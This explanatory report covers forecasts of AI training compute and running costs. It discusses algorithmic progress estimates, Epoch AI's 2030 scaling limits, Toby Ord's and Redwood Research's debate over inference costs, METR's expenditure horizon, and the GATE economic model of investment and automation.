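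The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked at how fast others catch up once a frontier model has reached some ability. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because a developer can train a small model on text generated by a larger one, and the small model's compute total doesn't include the compute used for the larger model. A forecaster who multiplied frontier spending by 60 every year would mistake the ease of imitation for progress at the frontier.

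### Whether the gain itself needs compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models and changed one component at a time, such as the way a model tracks word order. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer that current language models use, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Their effects overlapped, since multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7. Even with other inventions from the literature included, the total reduction at small scale was less than 100-fold.

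The rest seems to come from inventions that help more in larger models. The team's LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as its transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Neither design changed between the two comparisons, only the amount of training. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2023, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain. A factor of 352 came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and a factor of 3.7 came from dividing compute better between model size and training text, as DeepMind's Chinchilla paper recommended. Together, these two factors make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

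Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so most of the 3,360 is extrapolation, and the Direct Approach has shown that a scaling curve can be badly wrong far from its data. But the qualitative result is plausible, and it undermines the usual assumption in the supply formula that algorithms improve at a steady rate whatever happens to spending. If part of the gain appears only as runs grow, a slowdown in spending also slows the measured progress of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a different assumption, that researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to new algorithms.

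The result also means that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the starting point. If nobody invented anything after the transformer and developers simply trained larger ones each year, algorithms would appear to improve every year relative to the LSTM, because the gap widens with scale, but would not improve at all relative to the first transformer.

### Effective compute after reinforcement learning

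"The same performance" can mean the same prediction error, benchmark scores or time horizon, so effective compute can't be calculated until someone chooses one of these measures. The choice mattered less for models trained only to predict text, because the measures usually improved together. They can now diverge widely, as with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Their fitted conversion from scores to time horizons, which explains 85% of the variation, gives GPT-5 a horizon about eight times as long as GPT-4.5's. Whitfill and colleagues' exponent of 0.45 for how time horizon grows with effective compute then implies that GPT-5 had about 100 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5. But OpenAI trained GPT-5 with fewer actual FLOP, so algorithmic progress would have to account for slightly more than the whole hundredfold gain, within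 about half a year. Measured by prediction error on ordinary text, GPT-5 may well have had less effective compute than GPT-4.5, since its pretraining was smaller.

Both answers are valid, but only when paired with a requirement in the same terms. Combining a loss-based requirement with a benchmark-based gain makes the forecast date earlier without justification.

Estimates of effective compute also depend on the benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A Claude model can therefore rank above a Gemini model in effective compute on one test and below it on the other. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of a tenfold saving from reasoning training also varies with the benchmark.

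Even the count of physical FLOP has become ambiguous. In 2024 a dollar of post-training bought far more ability than a dollar of pretraining, so the sum of the two is a poor guide to a model's ability. When a company uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger. Including it makes the smaller model look inefficient, and leaving it out gives the very high rates of progress that MIRI found.

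### Earlier projections to 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated the largest training run that each of four physical limits would allow. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the researchers concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
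|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training runs because signals take time to pass through a model's layers and between chips, so each training step has a minimum duration no matter how many chips a developer adds.

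Data center construction has kept up with the study's projection. The study's compute range for training at one site assumed campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts in 2030, and by the conversion above, Hyperion could reach the bottom of that range, 10²⁸ FLOP, at the start of 2028. The treatment of data is more out of date. The study counted text, images and video for pretraining, but developers now also have to build practice tasks and automatic checks for reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI lists as a possible bottleneck. It is harder to judge whether training runs have kept up. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4, it would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in the middle of 2024, and Grok-3 passed that level about nine months later.

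Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder projection in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He estimated that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year from larger training runs and another half from better algorithms. He added a separate allowance for "unhobbling", changes such as tools or reasoning that let a model use abilities it already has. He expected the largest training clusters to have about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, a million in 2026, 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030.

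The clusters Aschenbrenner projected for 2024 and 2026 arrived on time. His trend implies a cluster of about 5.6 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, and Hyperion's planned 3.7 million is two thirds of that. His projection of raw compute for the best models was less accurate. By September 2025 they had gained less than half an order of magnitude over GPT-4, while his rate implied 1.25. Reasoning training, which he had counted as "unhobbling", made up for the shortfall, so he was roughly right about how quickly ability would grow but less accurate about the sources of that growth.

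### A projection to 2030

A rough projection can start from a largest training run of $2 billion at the end of 2026. That is consistent with OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget if half goes to research and 8% of that half goes to one run. At 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $2 billion buys 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and growth of four- to fivefold a year from 10²⁶ gives 1.3 to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026. Because Grok-3 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the trend points to a larger run, and the starting figure may be too low.

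The table follows three paths for spending over the next four years, all with FLOP per dollar improving by 30% a year. In one column, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. In the other, it triples only while compute grows at its present rate, and algorithmic progress slows in proportion when compute growth slows, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. Effective compute is the amount of compute that would be needed to get the same performance with end-of-2026 algorithms.

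| Spending on the largest run | Cost in 2030 | Physical FLOP | Effective FLOP, steady algorithms | Effective FLOP, algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | $160 billion | 4 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Triples in 2027, then grows 50% a year | $20 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| Stays at $2 billion | $2 billion | 5 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁹ | 10²⁸ |

The final training run in the top row almost exactly matches the median cap in Epoch AI's 2023 model, and is twice the size of the largest run that Epoch judged feasible in its 2024 study. It would need about 140 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, seven times as many as the industry had sold by the end of 2025. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's total compute bills also tripled every year, they would total more than $7 trillion in 2030, about 6% of world output in 2023. Spending that much looks out of reach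 unless AI has already transformed the economy. The middle row is closer to OpenAI's plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028 and task horizons lengthen more slowly as a result.

The last two columns are the same if spending keeps tripling, but they differ fivefold if it slows and 35-fold if it stops. Whether algorithms depend on compute therefore matters more to a forecaster who expects spending to slow.

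These totals can be compared with a requirement only if both use the same base year. Barnett's central range for the Direct Approach was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Threefold progress a year for four years, up to the end of 2026, multiplies every effective total by 81. That puts the top row near 3 × 10³³, the middle row between 6 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³², and the bottom row between 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³¹, all within Barnett's range. Eightfold progress a year over the same period would make each total another 50 times higher, a bigger change than the top row's extra $140 billion of spending makes.

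## Adding the cost of running the model

A company that could afford a large enough training run would also have to pay to run the finished system. It pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its customers, but every task adds to the running cost. The system becomes an affordable replacement for a human worker only when an hour of its work costs less than that worker's hourly wage.

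### Cost per hour against the wage

If one AI worker needs F floating-point operations per second to keep pace with a person, and a dollar buys P operations, then

$$\text{cost per hour} = \frac{3600\,F}{P}$$

On the price trend given earlier, P is about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at the end of 2026. The last column of the table shows how many copies the Colossus 2 data centre could run at once if its planned 1.1 million H100-equivalents work at a third of their peak speed.

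| FLOP/s per worker | Cost per hour | Copies on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (roughly GPT-4) | $0.04 | 37 million |
| 10¹⁵ (a common estimate for the brain) | $4 | 370,000 |
| 10¹⁶ (Cotra's assumption) | $40 | 37,000 |
| 10²⁰ (a high estimate for the brain) | $400,000 | 4 |

The GPT-4 row uses an estimate, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each writing 10 words a second. If the training took 100 days, each copy needs about 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. GPT-4 was cheap enough to use for almost any job, but it couldn't do most of them. The test requires the value of F for a system that can do the work, and nobody knows that value.

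The number of AI workers matters as well as their price. If each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run 6.7 million of them around the clock, matching the hours of 28 million people on 40-hour weeks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that there are about 30 million software engineers in the world, slightly more than those chips could have replaced.

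Counting FLOP also overstates how many copies the chips can run, because a model spends much of its time waiting for memory. For each token it writes, it has to read back a stored record of the text so far. Epoch AI estimated how fast Nvidia's two newest types of chip, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could serve an open model called Kimi K2.6. The chips could write 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of AI agents working through a large project. At 35 tokens a second for each user, that is enough to serve 570 million users at once with the shorter requests, or 14 million with the longer ones.

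Forecasts of the AI workforce differ widely. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed, but this assumes large gains from better algorithms and specialised chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

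### A forecast that turns on running costs

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made running costs central to their forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest that asked about AI able to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including running the AI, a share of its training cost and a robot body where the job needs one.

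Their estimate for the brain is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, about 100,000 times Cotra's. Cotra had counted about one operation each time a synapse passes on a signal, roughly once a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders added three orders of magnitude because imitating one real neuron takes an artificial network of about 1,000 units. They added two more because a neuron computes whether to fire about 100 times a second, even when it stays silent. They assumed an H100 would rent for $2.50 an hour and do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Their table of running costs, with some rows left out and the figures less coarsely rounded, looks like this:

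| FLOP/s per worker | Cost per hour at 2023 prices | Compute 10 times cheaper | Compute 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| 10¹⁷ | $250 | $25 | $2.50 |
| 10¹⁸ | $2,500 | $250 | $25 |
| 10²⁰ | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| 10²¹ | $2.5 million | $250,000 | $25,000 |

They expected compute to become 10 to 100 times cheaper by 2043, so a system that needs as much compute as their estimate for the brain would exceed the $25 limit in every column. Electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour for a worker that needs 10²¹ FLOP/s. They were nearly certain that if affordable AGI existed by 2043, it would be because it needed far less compute than the brain. Their 16% chance of meeting the limit therefore depends mostly on their guess about F.

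They then multiplied this chance by those of nine other conditions:

| Condition | Chance, given the ones above it |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
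| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. It would still be only 2.5% if running costs were certain to fall far enough, and about 4% if robots were also not needed.

The multiplication is correct only if each figure is conditional on everything above it, and people find conditional probabilities hard to estimate in their heads. Suppose that each of ten conditions has a 58% chance considered on its own. If they are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.4%, the same as theirs. Now suppose that AI is equally likely to go well, in which case each condition has a 90% chance, or badly, in which case each has a 26% chance. Each condition still has a 58% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now 17%. A forecaster who filled in the table with the overall figures would underestimate the chance of all ten by a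 factor of 40.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. They said they had assumed much faster construction of chip factories and power plants than they would otherwise expect, and a higher risk of war and regulation because AGI would alarm governments. Readers can't easily check whether they adjusted enough. A figure near one half, like their 46% for production, is defensible. AGI that already runs for under $25 an hour probably needs little compute, and so few chips, which favors a higher figure. But 100 million workers at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each would still need a billion H100s at full speed, about 50 times everything sold by the end of 2025.

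Their hardware assumptions have held up. At 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, running 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs $4 an hour in late 2026, which is still more than the $2.50 they allowed in 2023. They expected chips to improve by about 27% a year, close to Epoch AI's 30%.

Their figure for the compute per worker looks much too high for the work that AI can already do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI forecasting, used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5 to work out what AI agents cost per hour of human work. The cost ranged from $0.40 to $350, depending on the model and the length of the task. At $2.50 per H100-hour, that much money would buy between 1.6 × 10¹⁴ and 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 700 to 600,000 times less than 10²⁰. But these are software tasks of up to about two hours, and the agents fail at half of them.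 AI that could do everything might need far more compute for each hour of work.

### What a finished task costs

An hourly price hides the cost of failure. If an agent succeeds with probability p, each attempt costs c, and a person spends v worth of time checking each result, the average cost of a finished task is

$$\frac{c+v}{p}$$

provided that the checker can spot every failure and a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. On Ord's figures, GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour for tasks that take a person 45 minutes, so one attempt costs about $10. At a 50% success rate, a finished task takes two attempts on average. If an engineer paid $120 an hour needs ten minutes to check each one, the total is about $60, most of it for checking, and the engineer alone would cost $90. For two-hour tasks GPT-5 costs $120 an hour, the same as the engineer. Two attempts plus checking come to $520,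 more than twice the engineer's $240.

An agent's hourly cost therefore depends on the size of the job. Ord calls the point where a model is cheapest per hour its sweet spot, and found that the hourly cost there ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Beyond the sweet spot, each extra dollar buys less, until spending more makes little difference. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour at the start of this plateau, more than 30 times its lowest rate.

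METR (2026) turned this pattern into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person would achieve as much improvement as the agent. It tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two regular contributors, METR put the human cost of a 1% speed-up at 16 hours, or about $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then gave agents more than $10,000 and found horizons of $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when re-tested. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but beyond a few thousand dollars a person would have achieved more for the same money. Computer time for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone would not have helped much. METR thought its setup was wasteful but that fixing this would not change the horizons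 dramatically.

Even when an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, ten such runs don't beat a person with $10,000. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and the first run uses up most of them. This also complicates the head counts above, since a million copies of one model may not do the work of a million different people.

### Trading training for thinking time

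A developer can raise ability by training a larger model or by letting a model reason for longer on each problem. So a milestone corresponds to many combinations of training compute and running compute, and a single threshold for training compute describes just one of them. In its simplest form, if m is how many times more compute the system uses per task than some baseline,

$$R(m) = \frac{R_1}{m^{k}}$$

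where R₁ is the training requirement at the baseline and k is the exchange rate. The table is an illustration that assumes a baseline requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP, a running cost of $4 an hour and k = 1.

| Compute per task, relative to baseline | Training requirement (FLOP) | Running cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³⁰ | $4 |
| 10 | 10²⁹ | $40 |
| 100 | 10²⁸ | $400 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁷ | $4,000 |

If supply grows by 1.2 OOM a year, each row arrives ten months before the one above it. A developer with 10²⁸ FLOP could demonstrate the ability and might pay $400 an hour for help with its own research, but a company replacing $60-an-hour staff would have to wait for the 10²⁹ run or for running costs to fall. The first demonstration can therefore come before an affordable worker.

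The exchange rate is uncertain. Ord estimated it from the charts OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics exam, 100 times more running compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% by training would then take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, so k is about 2. This estimate covers only reinforcement learning compute, which was a small share of o1's total. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, that the charts have few points, and that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope at small scale.

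Longer thinking also has limits. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that running compute is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve sometimes. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that the earlier model could not do with any amount of thinking. On such tasks k is effectively zero, and only more or better training helps. Where longer thinking does help, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that the returns are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points over the range where most of the gains happen.

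Laws that rely on a single training-compute threshold face the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that the shift to longer reasoning may undermine the assumptions behind such thresholds.

### Whether recent progress was bought with running costs

If recent gains came mostly from longer reasoning, developers may soon reach the point where further gains cost more than a person's wage. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to measure how much of the gains came from longer reasoning. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model. He used Sonnet 3.7's scores at different lengths of reasoning to estimate what it would have scored if it had written only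 as much as the older model. He credited any remaining advantage over the older model to training and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

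The split describes what users pay for better than it describes what caused the gain, because without the training, the older model could not have made good use of reasoning 30 times as long. The analysis also covers only one pair of models from one company. Still, users pay about 30 times as much for the best mathematics scores. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord concluded that scaling compute will bring less progress than people expected, which pushes forecast dates later.

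Ord thinks the same thing is happening with agents. In the seven years after GPT-2, the number of parameters in leading models grew about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Better efficiency offset some of the added cost. On METR's chart, models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour of human work. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, but warned that he had data on few models and that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates.

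Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that longer tasks naturally take more tokens, just as they take a person more hours. If an AI's cost rises in proportion to the human cost, gains can continue indefinitely without pricing the AI out of the market. They can't if its cost rises as a fraction of the human cost. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with some exceptions such as gold-medal results in the mathematics olympiad.

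Greenblatt and Ord mostly agree on what to measure, since Ord's hourly cost divided by the human wage is Greenblatt's fraction. Ord says that if task length and cost both triple, nothing has become less economical. They disagree about whether the fraction has risen or fallen. Neither has settled this, because Ord has only a weak correlation from a handful of models and Greenblatt's charts use invented data to illustrate the idea. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested comparing how fast running costs double with how fast task lengths double, which METR could do with its own records.

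Epoch AI questioned how much the answer matters, because the cost of any given ability falls so quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of work that starts at $350 an hour, Ord's figure for o3 on its longest tasks, would fall to an engineer's wage of $120 in six to eight months. Work that starts at 100 times that wage would fall to it in two to three years.

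Ord could reply that the wait will grow if each new ability starts out costing a higher multiple of the wage than the last. That would be a problem for anyone who reads dates of economic impact directly off METR's trend. But the starting price would have to rise a lot to add more than a few years to the forecast, and uncertainty about the compute requirement already spans decades.

### Falling prices and scarce chips

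Other price data point in the same direction as Epoch AI's estimate but vary widely. Epoch AI found that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Its estimates of the yearly fall range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. It has since said that these figures are not ideal evidence, because they leave out reasoning models and because developers may have tuned cheap models to the benchmarks. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the improvement in the best scores has required more expensive models.

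These price falls depend on enough chips being available. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens Google processes was growing about tenfold a year, as was an outside estimate of the total for all providers. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple. Nvidia's newest chips could supply 20 billion a second for short requests, well above that range, but only 500 million for long requests, which is within it. Agents need long requests, so capacity for agents would run short first.

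Capacity has since grown faster than that estimate where it was tightest. In November Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If demand is still growing tenfold a year, it more than doubles relative to supply annually. But this growth partly reflects falling prices and would slow if prices rose.

A shortage of chips changes what the affordability test measures. Suppose that an AI worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which three H100s can supply at a third of their peak speed, and can do work worth $60 an hour. Companies would pay up to $20 an hour for each chip, many times the hourly cost of building and powering one. While chips stayed scarce, their owners could raise the rent towards that level, and an AI worker would cost nearly as much as the person it replaced. The number of chips would determine how many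 jobs AI could do, and a forecaster would have to work out how companies divide chips between training AI and running it, as GATE does.

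## Modelling investment and automation together

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) treats the split of chips between training AI and running it as one of several choices that depend on one another. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates quantities that other forecasters enter by hand, above all investment in AI. The Direct Approach extends a past trend in spending, and the Full Takeoff Model raises spending at preset rates once AI becomes useful. In GATE, investment today rises with the future value of automation, and the compute forecast follows from that investment.

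GATE models investment and automation together by imagining a planner who runs the whole world economy and knows in advance how much compute each task will take to automate. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption and four kinds of investment: AI chips, research on better chips, research on better software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also decides how much computing capacity goes to training. A computer searches for the sequence of choices that leaves people best off over the long run.

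### From spending to effective compute

Effective compute in GATE is C = QS. Q is the number of FLOP that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is the efficiency of software relative to 2025. The stock of chips grows with investment and loses 30% a year to wear and failure:

$$\dot Q = I_q H - 0.3\,Q$$

H is the computing capacity that a dollar buys at the normal price, and I_q is the value of the new chips at that price. The planner pays more than I_q when buying in a hurry, because factories and suppliers can't expand at once. With the default settings in *GATE*, the actual bill is

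$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{8H}\left[\left(1+\frac{2\,I_q H}{Q}\right)^{4}-1\right]$$

| Chips added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Cost, as a multiple of the normal price |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2 |
| 50% | 3.75 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 150% | 21 |

The fourth power means that large increases in spending buy surprisingly few extra chips. The model starts in 2025 with $200 billion a year of spending on chips. If the planner raises that 55-fold, to a tenth of world output, the formula gives only about 3.4 times as many new chips a year, because most of the money goes to the extra cost of producing them quickly.

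Research follows the same type of equation for hardware and software. For software it is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda}\, \Lambda(S)$$

where I is yearly spending on software research. With λ at 0.14, spending 100 times as much makes software improve only 1.9 times as fast. With φ at 0.32, every tenfold improvement halves the pace, because ideas get harder to find. Economists call growth models of this kind semi-endogenous: research drives progress, but the research effort has to keep growing to sustain it. The last factor, Λ, falls to zero as software nears a ceiling, which the paper puts at 10,000 times the 2025 level in one place and 100,000 times in another.

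Software improvements make every existing chip more productive, while hardware improvements benefit only the chips that the planner buys afterwards. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub called this distinction critical and said that, to his knowledge, nobody had modelled it before.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

GATE's automation curve is simpler than Davidson's schedule. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and the share stays there until compute reaches a threshold. After that, every tenfold increase automates the same additional share, until AI can do everything:

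$$f(C) = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\log_{10} C - (\log_{10} R - \Delta)}{\Delta}$$

R is the compute required for full automation, 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP by default, and Δ is the distance from the threshold to R in orders of magnitude (OOM). By default, Δ is 55% of the distance from the largest training run of early 2025 to R, or about 5.9 OOM, so each OOM past the threshold automates another 15% of tasks.

C in this formula is the size of the largest training run multiplied by an allowance for longer thinking. By default, AI can use up to 100,000 times more compute on a task, which is equivalent to a training run about 300 times larger. The largest run of early 2025, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, therefore counts as 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The planner has to supply the compute for the extra thinking. If a task calls for a training run ten times larger than any so far, AI can still do it, but running it takes 100 times the normal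 compute.

The table shows how far C has to grow from its 2025 level for three values of the requirement. The two alternative values are the ends of the range users can choose.

| Requirement for full automation (FLOP) | Automation starts to rise above 10% | AI can do 30% of tasks | AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 0.8 OOM | 1.7 OOM | 4.8 OOM |
| 10³⁶·⁵ (default) | 2.4 OOM | 3.7 OOM | 8.3 OOM |
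| 10⁴¹ | 4.4 OOM | 6.3 OOM | 12.8 OOM |

Raising the compute requirement for full automation by eight orders of magnitude raises the compute needed for 30% automation by less than five. Economic growth in GATE speeds up long before full automation, so changing the requirement shifts the date of the speed-up less than the date of full automation.

GATE takes its default compute requirement for full automation from Cotra's biological anchors, but the figure looks too high on her evidence, which makes the default forecast of full automation too late. Davidson read Cotra's median as 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute in 2025 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year in between, 10³⁵ FLOP becomes about 4 × 10³², and GATE's default is nearly 8,000 times that. Davidson added only a factor of ten to get from transformative AI to full automation, which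 is far too little to account for the difference.

Running an AI that replaces one worker takes from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. At 2025 prices the chips would cost a tenth of a cent and $1 million respectively. At the 30% mark they would cost about 50 cents, once a large enough training run has been done. AI workers are therefore almost free in the early stages of automation, and the tasks that people still do limit output.

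### From automated tasks to output

World output depends on a labour input N and ordinary capital K:

$$Y = A\,N^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

N combines the work that people and AI do on each task, using Davidson's formula. Its parameter ρ is −0.65 by default, and a negative ρ means too little work on any one task limits the total. General productivity, A, is constant, so AI raises output only by adding labour.

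The effect of ρ is easiest to see if AI does an unlimited amount of every task it can do. The table shows how many times larger N becomes when the automated share rises from 10% to 50%. In one column, displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks, and in the other they never find new work, which is the harshest case users can choose.

| ρ | Workers move freely | Workers never move |
|---|---|---|
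| −0.2 | 34 | 19 |
| −0.65 (default) | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| −5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

A forecaster who believes in strong bottlenecks and a rigid labour market would expect little growth from automating half of all work, while one who uses the assumptions at the other end of the table would expect explosive growth. The evidence for the default is weak. It comes from a survey of studies on how easily the American economy substitutes capital for labour, which may differ from how easily one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another.

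### One run of the model

The planner chooses consumption per person, c, to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty u(c)\,e^{-(\beta-g_L)t}\,dt, \qquad u'(c)=c^{-\eta}$$

where u is the benefit a person gets from consumption, u′ is the benefit of one more dollar, and g_L is population growth. β, 5% a year, is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. η, 1.45 by default, says how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When people become twice as rich, another dollar is worth 37% as much to them. This makes the planner reluctant to take consumption from people today for the sake of their much richer successors.

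In the default run, the planner puts about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, taking much of it from ordinary capital. These first investments earn almost nothing, because bigger training runs bring no new automation until C has grown more than 200-fold. The planner makes them anyway because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and investing early brings forward the time when AI could eventually do all of their work. As chips accumulate and training runs grow, AI passes the threshold and takes over more tasks, and people move to the tasks that remain. Output rises, which leaves more to spend on chips even as consumption also rises, and the cycle repeats.

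Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which economists in this debate call explosive, takes 50% to 70% automation. A rough calculation shows why 30% automation can be enough for 20% growth. Going from 10% to 30% automation multiplies N by up to 1.9, and so output by up to 1.5, even with no new capital. Spread over two years, that is growth of up to 23% a year.

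According to the announcement of *GATE*, even under conservative assumptions, the world could gather enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks, and growth during this period would be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%. The announcement gives no year for full automation.

The default run also has growth of 23% in 2027. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, found this figure hard to believe, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call it extremely unlikely. In its user guide, Epoch AI says that GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It also says that the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern.

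Some of the unreliability arises because the search for the best plan can settle on a poor answer. Epoch AI therefore advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether a surprising result persists. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member describes the method as "clunky".

GATE is a particularly poor guide to the period around and after full automation. In the model, larger training runs are useful only because they automate more tasks or make automated ones cheaper. Once AI can do everything people do, neither benefit remains, and training compute falls to zero. In reality, a company might well keep training AI to do things no person can.

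### Adding frictions

Potlogea and Ho tested three additions to the model that might moderate its default results. The first, an "R&D wedge", divides research spending by a factor they set at 10, because companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and so do less of it. For labour frictions, they assumed that displaced workers never move to other tasks. For investor uncertainty, they had the planner face a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks.

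The wedge alone barely changed investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty lowered investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three frictions, output still grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their 20th-century peak, and growth became explosive around full automation.

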